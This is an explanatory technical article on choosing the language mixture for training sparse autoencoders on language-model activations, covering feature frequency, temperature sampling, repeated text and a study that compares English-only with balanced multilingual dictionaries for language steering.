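# Choosing the language mixture for training sparse autoencoders: upsampling, separate dictionaries and fine-tuning

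## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of their training text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into separate parts, called features, that people can try to interpret. Researchers use SAEs to see which concepts a model represents at a given point in a text, to monitor a model for particular concepts, and to steer its output by strengthening or weakening them. Developers train an SAE on the internal activity recorded while the language model processes a body of text. For most SAEs that text has been English, as *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) points out, and features that belong to other languages then tend to be weak or missing. Possible remedies range from changing the proportions of languages in the text to training a new SAE for each language or subject.

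### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the report on a collection of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's open Qwen models, the list has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. Reading the entries one at a time is often unhelpful, because a single entry can respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap.

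This works when few concepts are present at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. Its vector would be roughly a weighted sum of a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for events in England and a handful of others, drawn from a very large stock of directions. An SAE is trained to recover that stock from the vectors alone. Each direction it learns, together with an activation strength on every token, is a feature, and the set of features is a dictionary. A feature may or may not match a concept that the model uses.

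### Encoder, decoder and loss

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, taken from one layer of a model run on the Pile, a large public collection of web text. Later runs are far larger. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4.

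The SAE handles one vector $x$ at a time. Its encoder computes an activation strength for each of the $F$ features:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned values that determine what feature $i$ responds to, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The $F$ strengths form the sparse code, in which all but a few entries should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

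$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these values to make a loss small. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following one for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\right]$$

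The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the sampled tokens, so the learned dictionary depends on the choice of text.

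Three versions of the SAE differ in how they keep the code sparse. The ReLU version uses the penalty above, which also pushes all strengths towards zero. The TopK version of Gao and colleagues keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. The JumpReLU version from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold for that feature, and its penalty counts the active features. Both newer versions are still in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama.

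### Measuring a dictionary

A dictionary's width is its number of features. Qwen-Scope offers widths from about 32,000 to 128,000, and the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. L0 is 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope and below 300 in the Claude dictionaries.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the average vector. The Claude dictionaries reach at least 0.65. Explained variance is hard to interpret without the L0, since more active features make reconstruction easier. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports 0.763 for a JumpReLU dictionary and 0.681 for a TopK dictionary at the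 same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but the JumpReLU dictionary had about 100 active features per token and the TopK dictionary had 32.

Explained variance gives most weight to directions that vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. Researchers can avoid this problem with a behavioural test, in which they replace the original vector with the reconstruction while the model runs and measure the rise in the model's loss, meaning how much worse it becomes at predicting text. How large the rise looks depends on the comparison. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary spliced in, kept 98.2% of its advantage over a version with the vector set to zero. They preferred a harsher comparison, in which the spliced model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

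All these figures are averages over a sample of text, so they depend heavily on the sample's mix of languages. Suppose a dictionary explains 0.80 of the variance on English and 0.40 on Hindi. If activations vary equally in both languages, it would score about 0.78 on a test sample with 95% English and 5% Hindi, only slightly below its English score despite the failure on Hindi.

A dead feature never, or almost never, activates, so it uses compute but contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million by changing the initial weights and adding a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error. The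 count also depends on the test text, since a feature for Thai script will look dead on English text.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary represents one concept with several narrower features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry" features in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a small "l". Such splits can be useful, but they can also be products of the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, where a 1,000-feature dictionary had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary. Separate English and French features for one concept are therefore weak evidence that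 the model represents that concept separately in each language.

Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some tokens where it should, because a more specific feature has taken over its part of the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that tracks words starting with "S" fairly accurately but does not activate on "short", which has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with "S", so if the "short" feature includes the "S" direction, one active feature can replace two without making the reconstruction worse. In a simulation with four known concepts, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when the researchers made one concept occur only together with another. Languages have the same nested structure, since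 every German noun is also a German word, so a feature for German text could likewise fail to activate on words that have their own features.

### Why frequency in the text matters

The loss is an average over sampled tokens, so each concept is weighted by how often it occurs. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) write the expected loss as a sum over concepts, $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which concept $i$ is present and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that concept when $n_i$ features cover it. If every concept is equally strong and needs exactly one feature, the loss is lowest when a dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most frequent concepts.

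A dictionary with room for one feature can cover only one of two equally strong concepts, A and B. In a hypothetical sample of a million tokens, A is present on 10,000 and B on 100, and each occurrence of the uncovered concept adds one unit of error. A feature for A leaves 100 units of error and a feature for B leaves 10,000, so training will favour A, however much the researcher cares about B. A second feature would cover B. With only one feature, training would favour B if text containing B became more than a hundred times as common relative to text containing A. At the original frequencies, the two concepts would contribute equal error if B's activations were ten times as strong, because the error is squared.

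The calculation simplifies real activations by assuming that concepts do not overlap and that each feature serves a single concept. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates this. They also show how extra width can fail to help. A common concept that varies along a curve, as the days of the week do in some models, may take up many features, each covering a small stretch of the curve. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts for this reason. They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way.

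The basic link with frequency has more support. Peng and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that wider dictionaries recover more concepts, in order of how common those concepts are in the training text. If so, most features of a narrow dictionary should also appear in wider ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in every wider dictionary, up to 131,000. Shi and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. Templeton and colleagues found a similar dependence on frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet.

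A rare concept can also be absent from the sample. Koriagin and colleagues note that if tokens were independent draws, a concept present on a share $p$ of tokens would be missing from a sample of $U$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, the probability is 37% in a sample of one million and under 1% in a sample of five million. Neighbouring tokens in real text are related, so the formula is only a rough guide. Repeating the sample during training gives more chances to fit the concepts in it but cannot add missing ones.

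Sampling a language with little text more often means repeating the same documents. Koriagin and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by fixing the total training at 1.28 billion tokens and varying how many of them were distinct. A dictionary of about 16,000 features came within 0.005 of its best explained variance with 20 million distinct tokens, repeated 64 times, while a dictionary of about 128,000 needed 160 million. In shorter runs, a dictionary of about 32,000 features needed 80 million distinct tokens for mathematical text and 40 million for Python code. These results suggest that text can be repeated many times with little loss, but that wider dictionaries need more distinct text. The experiments varied the whole sample rather than one language's portion of it, so they do not show how often a small language's text can be repeated within a large mixture.

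### Strategies for choosing the text

Researchers choose a dictionary's training text separately from the language model's. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several public collections of dictionaries. The Llama Scope dictionaries were trained on SlimPajama, the Qwen-Scope dictionaries on Qwen's private pretraining data, and the paper's own dictionaries for Qwen3 on FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset of educational web pages. The dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also differ in their training text. Those for Llama 3.2 1B were trained on the multilingual corpus RedPajama v2, and those for Gemma 2 mainly on English text. A model may therefore handle a language well even if its dictionary was trained on almost no text in that language.

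Proportional sampling draws each language or topic according to its share of the source corpus. Upsampling draws a language or topic more often than its share. A balanced mixture gives every language the same number of tokens. Developers of language models often choose a mixture between proportional and balanced. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses smoothed sampling, which raises each language's share to a power below one and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. English makes up 19.38% of its 12-language mixture and 5.68% of its 200-language mixture, compared with 8.33% and 0.5% in balanced mixtures.

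A separate dictionary is trained from scratch on only one language or domain. Fine-tuning starts with a general dictionary, trained on broad web text, and continues training it on the language or domain of interest, which changes its existing features. A residual dictionary is a small second dictionary trained on the new text to reconstruct the frozen general dictionary's error, $x - \hat{x}$. Its output is added to the general reconstruction as a correction.

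Each strategy involves trade-offs in compute, in split or duplicated features, and in how easily researchers can compare the features afterwards. Templeton and colleagues explain that the compute for a training run grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so ten separate dictionaries of the same width and training length take ten times as much compute as one. According to a figure cited by Shi and colleagues, training Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 dictionaries, took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

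A sparse autoencoder can represent a concept that occurs in many languages with one shared feature or with a separate feature for each language. In a dictionary of fixed width, each duplicate feature takes up a slot that could have represented another concept. Separate dictionaries for each language will repeat common concepts. Upsampling a language might also encourage duplicates within a single dictionary, because it makes that language's variants of a concept more frequent in the training text.

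Features from different training runs are hard to compare because a feature's number in one dictionary has no meaning in another. To find out whether a French and a Hindi dictionary both cover a concept, researchers have to match features by their directions or by the tokens on which they activate, and many features may have no match. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five kinds of text and found that 26 to 59% of features matched between any two of them. Those dictionaries came from embedding models, and the share could differ for models that generate text.

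## Claude 3 Sonnet: concept frequency and oversampling

Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet provide the most direct measurement of how a concept's frequency affects its chance of getting a feature. Templeton and colleagues trained all three on the model's middle layer. They used text similar to parts of the model's own training data, with no images and none of the human-assistant conversations that Anthropic uses for fine-tuning. Each run used its text only once.

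The number of live features matters more for coverage than the dictionary's width. The dictionaries with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features have about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live ones.

### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a dictionary covers a concept by giving the model a short prompt ending in that concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five features that activated most strongly on the last token, and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass.

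Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. The gaps were therefore in the dictionary rather than the model. Some of the boroughs without an identified feature may have had one that ranked below the top five.

The researchers then compared coverage with frequency for four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each category whose names are single words with few other meanings. To estimate frequency, they counted how often each name appeared with a space on either side in text similar to the training text. The count was imperfect because it included uses of "lead" that don't refer to the metal.

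Common elements almost always had a feature and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or roughly once per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once per 12 million for the largest. The threshold was similar across the four categories. After the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the three dictionaries followed nearly the same S-shaped curve, with coverage falling gradually around the threshold.

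Templeton and colleagues suggest this may be connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most frequent one. Under that law, a dictionary that covers ten times as many concepts reaches concepts that are ten times as rare. They conclude that a concept found once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. This is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates the measured relation about 80-fold beyond their largest dictionary.

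Covering rare concepts only by making the dictionary wider would take a great deal of compute. Templeton and colleagues note that if training needs a fixed number of occurrences to learn each feature, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Reaching concepts ten times as rare would then take ten times the features and ten times the text, or about a hundred times the compute. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times the compute. Changing the proportions of the training text adds no compute if the run stays the same length.

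Dictionaries for images can also miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a case with bird photographs in which purple underparts were too rare for the dictionary to learn a dedicated feature.

The dictionaries' training text closely resembled the model's, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the model's text or in the dictionaries'. Upsampling changes only the dictionary's text. If Claude 3 Sonnet represents rare boroughs weakly because it seldom read about them, training the dictionary on more text about them may help less than the relation with frequency suggests.

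A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. The reconstruction might then be adequate, but a researcher looking for a single New York City feature to monitor or steer would not find one.

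### A rare language in the mixture

The relation gives a simple prediction for languages. Suppose a language makes up a share $s$ of the training text, and a concept that occurs only in that language has frequency $f$ within it. Its frequency in the whole mixture is $s \times f$. In a dictionary with $N$ live features, the concept has roughly an even chance of a feature when

$$s \times f \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

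Suppose a concept occurs once per million tokens of a language that makes up 0.1% of the training text. It then occurs once per billion tokens overall, and a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including one for it. If the language's share rises to 5%, the concept occurs once per 20 million tokens and needs about 20 million live features, still more than the 12 million in the largest Claude dictionary. That dictionary would have an even chance if the language's share were about 8%. A dictionary with 1 million live features would have an even chance only if all of the text were in that language.

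With 12 million live features, the dictionary should cover concepts that occur at least once per 12,000 tokens of a language that makes up 0.1% of the training data. If the language makes up 5%, the threshold is once per 600,000 tokens. A general dictionary may therefore have features for a small language's most frequent words and grammatical forms but lack them for less common concepts, such as local institutions or places.

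However, upsampling one language should not help the dictionary learn a concept that every language expresses equally often, provided that the dictionary represents it with a feature shared across languages. If the concept occurs once per million tokens in each language, it occurs once per million tokens in any mixture of them. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries contain such shared features. Templeton and colleagues tested one for the Golden Gate Bridge on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It had the highest average activation of any feature in each language tested. The researchers had selected this feature for its clear meaning, so it may not be typical.

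Upsampling also makes everything else in the mixture rarer, and the size of this effect depends mainly on how many languages the researcher upsamples. Raising one language from 0.1% to 5% reduces the rest of the mixture from 99.9% to 95%. An English concept that occurred once per 10 million tokens then occurs about once per 10.5 million, which should hardly affect its chance of getting a feature. Raising ten such languages from 0.1% to 5% each would reduce the rest from 99% to 50%, making its concepts about half as frequent.

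### Anthropic's trial with a single topic

A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2024) describes a trial of upsampling a topic instead of a language. The team had found few features specific to biological weapons, even in the dictionary with 34 million features. The most relevant features covered dangerous or illegal items in general. After the team added synthetic text about the topic to the training data, training produced narrower features for particular aspects of dangerous biology, and one of these became the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts on the subject.

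The result is in the direction that the frequency relation predicts. It also suggests that Claude 3 Sonnet already represented distinctions that the earlier dictionary had missed, since the team changed only the dictionary's training text. But Anthropic presents the result as preliminary and asks readers to treat it like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The note contains no numbers, so it is unclear how much text the team added, how many new features appeared and whether other topics lost features. A dictionary has a limited number of features, so some loss is likely, though the new features might have replaced dead ones. The artificial text may also have a recognisable style, and a feature could respond partly to that style. Testing the features on text written by people would help to rule this out.

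### Temperature sampling

A researcher who upsamples a single topic can choose its share by hand. For dozens of languages, it is more practical to use a rule. The usual one in language-model training is smoothed sampling, also called temperature sampling. If language $l$ has a share $p_l$ of the source corpus, its share of the training text is

$$q_l = \frac{p_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The sum runs over all languages. Many papers give a temperature $\tau$ instead of the exponent $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1/\tau$, so a higher temperature means a more even mixture. An exponent of 1 gives proportional sampling, and an exponent of 0 gives a balanced mixture.

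The rule shrinks the ratios between languages. If one language has 90 times as much text as another, an exponent of 0.3 reduces the ratio to $90^{0.3}$, or about 3.9. The languages stay in the same order by size, and the smallest ones gain the most in relative terms.

Suppose three languages make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a corpus of one billion tokens. Raising these shares to the power of 0.3 gives about 0.969, 0.486 and 0.251, which add up to 1.706. Dividing each by this sum gives new shares of about 57%, 28% and 15%. The table shows the results for a training run of one billion tokens. The smallest language has 10 million distinct tokens, and the last column is for a concept that occurs once per million tokens of that language and nowhere else.

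| Exponent | Shares of the three languages | Tokens drawn from the smallest | Passes over its text | Frequency of the concept in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 10 million | 1 | once per 100 million |
| 0.7 | 80.5%, 16.1%, 3.4% | 34 million | 3.4 | once per 29 million |
| 0.3 | 56.8%, 28.5%, 14.7% | 147 million | about 15 | once per 6.8 million |
| 0 | 33.3% each | 333 million | about 33 | once per 3 million |

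At an exponent of 0.3, the concept is almost 15 times as frequent as under proportional sampling. The largest language then supplies only 568 million of its 900 million available tokens, so a concept specific to that language becomes about 37% less frequent.

The rule cannot help a language that the corpus lacks, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, RedPajama v2, the corpus used to train the public Llama 3.2 1B dictionaries, consists mainly of English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Even a strongly smoothed sample of it would do little for most of the world's languages, so developers would have to add text from other sources.

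### Repeating scarce text

In the example, the concept occurs about ten times in the smallest language's 10 million distinct tokens. At an exponent of 0.3, it appears about 147 times during training, but always in the same ten passages. A feature learned from so few contexts may fit those passages instead of the concept.

Repeating text affects a dictionary slightly differently than it affects a language model. The language model does not change while the dictionary trains, so a passage produces the same activation vectors on every pass. Sampling a passage 15 times is much like multiplying its reconstruction error by 15 in the loss.

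Researchers have measured the declining value of repeated text mainly in language models. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training experiments on multilingual data and fitted a formula for it. Suppose a run draws $D$ tokens from a language with $U$ distinct tokens. If $D$ is larger than $U$, the formula treats the draws as equivalent to the following amount of new text:

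$$U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-r(D/U - 1)}}{r}\right]$$

The first pass counts in full and each later pass counts for less. The parameter $r$ controls how quickly the value falls, and the total cannot exceed $U(1 + 1/r)$. With a hypothetical $r$ of 0.1, 15 passes would be equivalent to about 8.5 passes of new text, and 33 passes to about 10.6. In the example above, moving from an exponent of 0.3 to a balanced mixture would then more than double the repetition while adding the equivalent of about two passes of new text. The largest language's share of the mixture would fall from 57% to 33%.

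Experiments by Longpre and colleagues showed diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili after many passes over the text. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* found that, for a larger model trained on 200 languages, a formula that ignored repetition made its worst predictions for languages whose text was repeated many times. Accounting for repetition reduced the average prediction error from 0.316 to 0.173. The same paper cites earlier work in which a few passes over a text were nearly as valuable as new text. For language models, then, the 3.4 passes at an exponent of 0.7 would probably do little harm, while 33 passes would waste much of the run.

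Experiments by Koriagin and colleagues suggest that dictionaries may tolerate more repetition. But the experiments relied on explained variance, which can stay high even if the features for rare concepts are poor, so they are weak evidence that a dictionary can learn good features for a small language from 10 million tokens.

### Evidence from language-model training

Language-model developers choose quite different exponents. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* uses 0.3, following work from 2020 and 2021. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of how to split Southeast Asian languages into tokens, uses a temperature of 1.21, or an exponent of about 0.83. This lowers English's share of the training text only from 94.3% to 89.7%, the same share as in the data for Meta's Llama 2.

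*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) directly compares several exponents. The team behind Gamayun, a small multilingual model with an emphasis on Russian, trained models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and measured their perplexity in each language. Perplexity reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Sampling | English | Russian | Bulgarian | Scarcest language tested |
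|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (exponent 1) | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Exponent 0.7 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Exponent 0.3 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.92 | 3.22 |

Compared with proportional sampling, an exponent of 0.3 improved perplexity by 17% in the scarcest language but worsened it by 14% in English. An exponent of 0.7 achieved almost half of that improvement and raised English perplexity by only about 1%. The Gamayun team nevertheless kept proportional sampling because it cared most about English and Russian.

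The team also tried UniMax, which limits how many times training may repeat a language's text and divides the remaining tokens evenly among the other languages. With a limit of six repeats, it did worse than proportional sampling in English and Russian and no better in Bulgarian or the scarcest language. Limiting repetition was evidently not enough to make a more even mixture worthwhile in this setting.

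Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with 40% in English and the rest divided among 25 to 400 other languages. With proportional sampling, the loss in the languages already included stayed stable as they added more. With a sampling exponent of about 0.3, it rose by up to 0.1 between 25 and 400 languages.

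Part of the reason is that smoothing takes tokens from languages with moderate or large amounts of text and gives them to languages with very little. Foroutan and colleagues also blame text quality, since web text in these languages tends to be noisy and upsampling amplifies the noise. They recommend collecting and cleaning more text in these languages rather than relying on elaborate balancing.

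English scores were also lower under smoothing, even though English received the same number of tokens in every run. With 400 other languages, the average English benchmark score was 49.6% under proportional sampling and 42.1% under smoothing. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger amounts of German, French and other related languages under proportional sampling. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because with 25 other languages the benchmark gap was almost as large even though English loss was practically the same under both methods.

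The Gamayun team's web corpus also contained low-quality text, such as leftover page code, advertisements and nearly empty pages, especially outside English. Beyond a certain point, adding more Chinese text from this corpus barely improved the model's Chinese but kept harming its English. Upsampling similar text to train a dictionary could produce features for a small language's advertisements and page layouts rather than its vocabulary and grammar.

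These results do not transfer directly to dictionaries, because upsampling a language gives a language model more chances to learn it, while a dictionary can only separate what the model has already learned. The benefits of related languages may also differ. German text can teach a language model things that help with English, but it helps a dictionary with English only as far as the two languages share features.

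### Tests on dictionaries

No published study appears to have compared different exponents for weighting the languages in a dictionary's training text. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a different rule. It draws its non-English text from the 128 largest non-English editions of Wikipedia and weights each edition by its number of active users, as a rough indicator of quality. An edition with many short or automatically generated articles but few active users therefore receives a small share.

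The closest experiment on sampling selected activation vectors rather than languages. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for three language models on subsets of 5 to 50 million vectors. They chose some subsets at random and others with farthest-point sampling, which favours vectors far from those already selected. This overrepresents unusual vectors, somewhat as temperature sampling overrepresents small languages.

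Random selection better preserved the model's predictions when the researchers replaced its activations with reconstructions. Features from farthest-point sampling were easier to describe in 79% of matched comparisons. The researchers measured this by having a language model describe each feature from examples, then checking how well the description predicted the feature's activation on new text.

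Upsampling languages might involve the same trade-off, but the comparison is complicated because farthest-point sampling also selected longer vectors, raising their average length by 19 to 29% in Gemma 2 2B. The stronger activations, rather than the greater variety, may have made the features easier to describe. Testing on text with the original proportions also puts any other mixture at a disadvantage, so a fair test of temperature sampling would have to report results for each language separately.

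Ghosh and colleagues also give a reason for caution about languages with little text. They compared dictionaries trained on small random subsets with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million vectors. In one type of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a feature in the reference after 5 million vectors, compared with 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 50 million vectors. A dictionary may therefore reconstruct a language with little text well, even though many of its features for that language would change with more text.

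The available evidence on languages is for an exponent of 0, the extreme case in which each language contributes the same amount of text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* compares dictionaries trained on such a mixture of 21 languages with dictionaries trained only on English.

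## Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2: English-only against balanced training

Researchers at Saarland University and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) published *Multilingual Steering by Design* in May 2026. For each of two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, they trained one set of dictionaries on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in 21 languages, with the same number of tokens from each language.

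Both sets used JumpReLU dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty, learning rate and number of training steps. The Llama dictionaries have about 33,000 features and the Gemma ones about 16,000, to match the dictionary sizes in Llama Scope and Gemma Scope. The researchers give results for five layers of each model, from layer 6 to 25 in Llama and from layer 6 to 40 in Gemma.

Even with these controls, one set may have had more active features per token than the other, because the same penalty can lead to a different L0 on different text. The researchers report neither L0 nor explained variance.

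The mixture gives each of the 21 languages equal weight, so language families with more members get more of the text. Seven of the languages are Germanic, including English, and four are Romance. A grammatical feature common to the Germanic languages could appear in a third of the text, while one found only in Tibetan would be limited to less than 5%.

### 2.1 billion or 123 million tokens

The researchers say they trained both sets on 2.1 billion tokens, which would be 100 million per language in the balanced set. But their training settings, 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, imply only about 123 million tokens per run, and they give the same figure in their computing budget. A run took about three hours on one GPU.

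Training probably drew 123 million tokens from an assembled corpus of 2.1 billion, or about 6%. If so, each language contributed only 5.85 million tokens to a balanced dictionary, compared with 123 million tokens of English for an English-only one.

Such a short run probably worsens average reconstruction only slightly. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of similar width at layer 15 of the same Llama model and reached an explained variance of 0.661 with 128 million tokens and 0.681 with ten times as many. However, they trained on English text, and a dictionary may need longer to fit 21 languages.

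The dictionary's width may limit what it learns more than the amount of training text does. If the frequency relation from Claude 3 Sonnet holds here, a concept found in only one of the 21 languages would have to occur about once per 1,600 tokens of that language to have an even chance of getting one of 33,000 live features. The training text would contain several thousand examples of such a concept, which is enough to learn it, but the dictionary would have little room for anything rarer. This is a rough estimate because the relation comes from a different model and much wider dictionaries.

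### Steering with language vectors

The researchers tested the dictionaries by using them to change the language the model writes in. For each language, they averaged the sparse codes of all its tokens in a set of sample sentences and subtracted the average over all other languages. The result is a language vector $w$ with one entry $w_i$ per feature, which is positive if the feature is more active on average in that language than in the others.

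To steer the model, they encoded an activation vector $x$, added $\alpha w$ to its sparse code and decoded the result. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Finally, they added back the dictionary's original reconstruction error, so that steering would not also remove whatever the dictionary had failed to capture. The decoder only computes a weighted sum of directions, so these steps simplify to

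$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{F} w_i\, d_i$$

Steering therefore adds the same vector to every activation. At a strength of 1, that vector is the dictionary's average reconstruction of the target language minus its average reconstruction of the other languages. A dictionary that reconstructed these averages perfectly would produce the same vector as subtracting the average activations directly, which requires no dictionary.

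The test is a weak measure of coverage because a dictionary can do well if it preserves the average difference between languages, even if it lacks features for most of the concepts specific to each one. The result tables contain no scores for steering with average activations, so they do not show whether any dictionary improves on that simpler method.

The main task was translating sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of parallel text in about 200 languages. The model received an English sentence and an instruction, written in a language such as German, to translate it. The researchers then steered the model towards another language, such as Arabic, and counted an Arabic translation as a success. They tested all 380 ordered pairs of the 20 non-English languages, with about 1,000 sentences per language. In a smaller task, the model had to summarise 108 English articles in Spanish, Russian,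 Arabic, Hindi or Turkish.

Language identification is the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier assigns to the intended language. For translations, SpBLEU measures how many short sequences of word pieces the output shares with a reference translation. COMET uses a neural network to estimate translation quality, based on the source sentence and the reference, and agrees with human judgements better than SpBLEU does. For summaries, ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the output and a reference summary, with gaps allowed. LaSE measures how similar the two are in meaning. Higher scores are better on all five metrics.

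### Results

The table gives the translation scores at the layers that the researchers identify as best for steering.

| Model and layer | Dictionary | Language identification | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 14 | Balanced | 54.4% | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| | English-only | 52.2% | 24.9 | 73.2 |
| | Gemma Scope | 45.0% | 15.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemma, layer 23 | Balanced | 24.3% | 19.7 | 58.2 |
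| | English-only | 21.7% | 18.9 | 55.3 |
| | Gemma Scope | 25.3% | 12.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama, layer 13 | Balanced | 58.2% | 16.1 | 66.3 |
| | English-only | 62.1% | 12.2 | 60.4 |
| | Llama Scope | 0.5% | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama, layer 15 | Balanced | 57.0% | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| | English-only | 60.9% | 21.0 | 71.6 |
| | Llama Scope | 0.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The English-only dictionaries did surprisingly well. At layer 14 of Gemma, where steering worked best, they performed about as well as the balanced ones. The balanced dictionaries had a clearer advantage at layer 23, but steering there produced the intended language only about a quarter of the time.

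On Llama, balanced training improved the translations but made the model less likely to write in the intended language. The English-only dictionaries scored higher on language identification at four of the five layers. This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that balanced dictionaries did consistently better on both language identification and quality.

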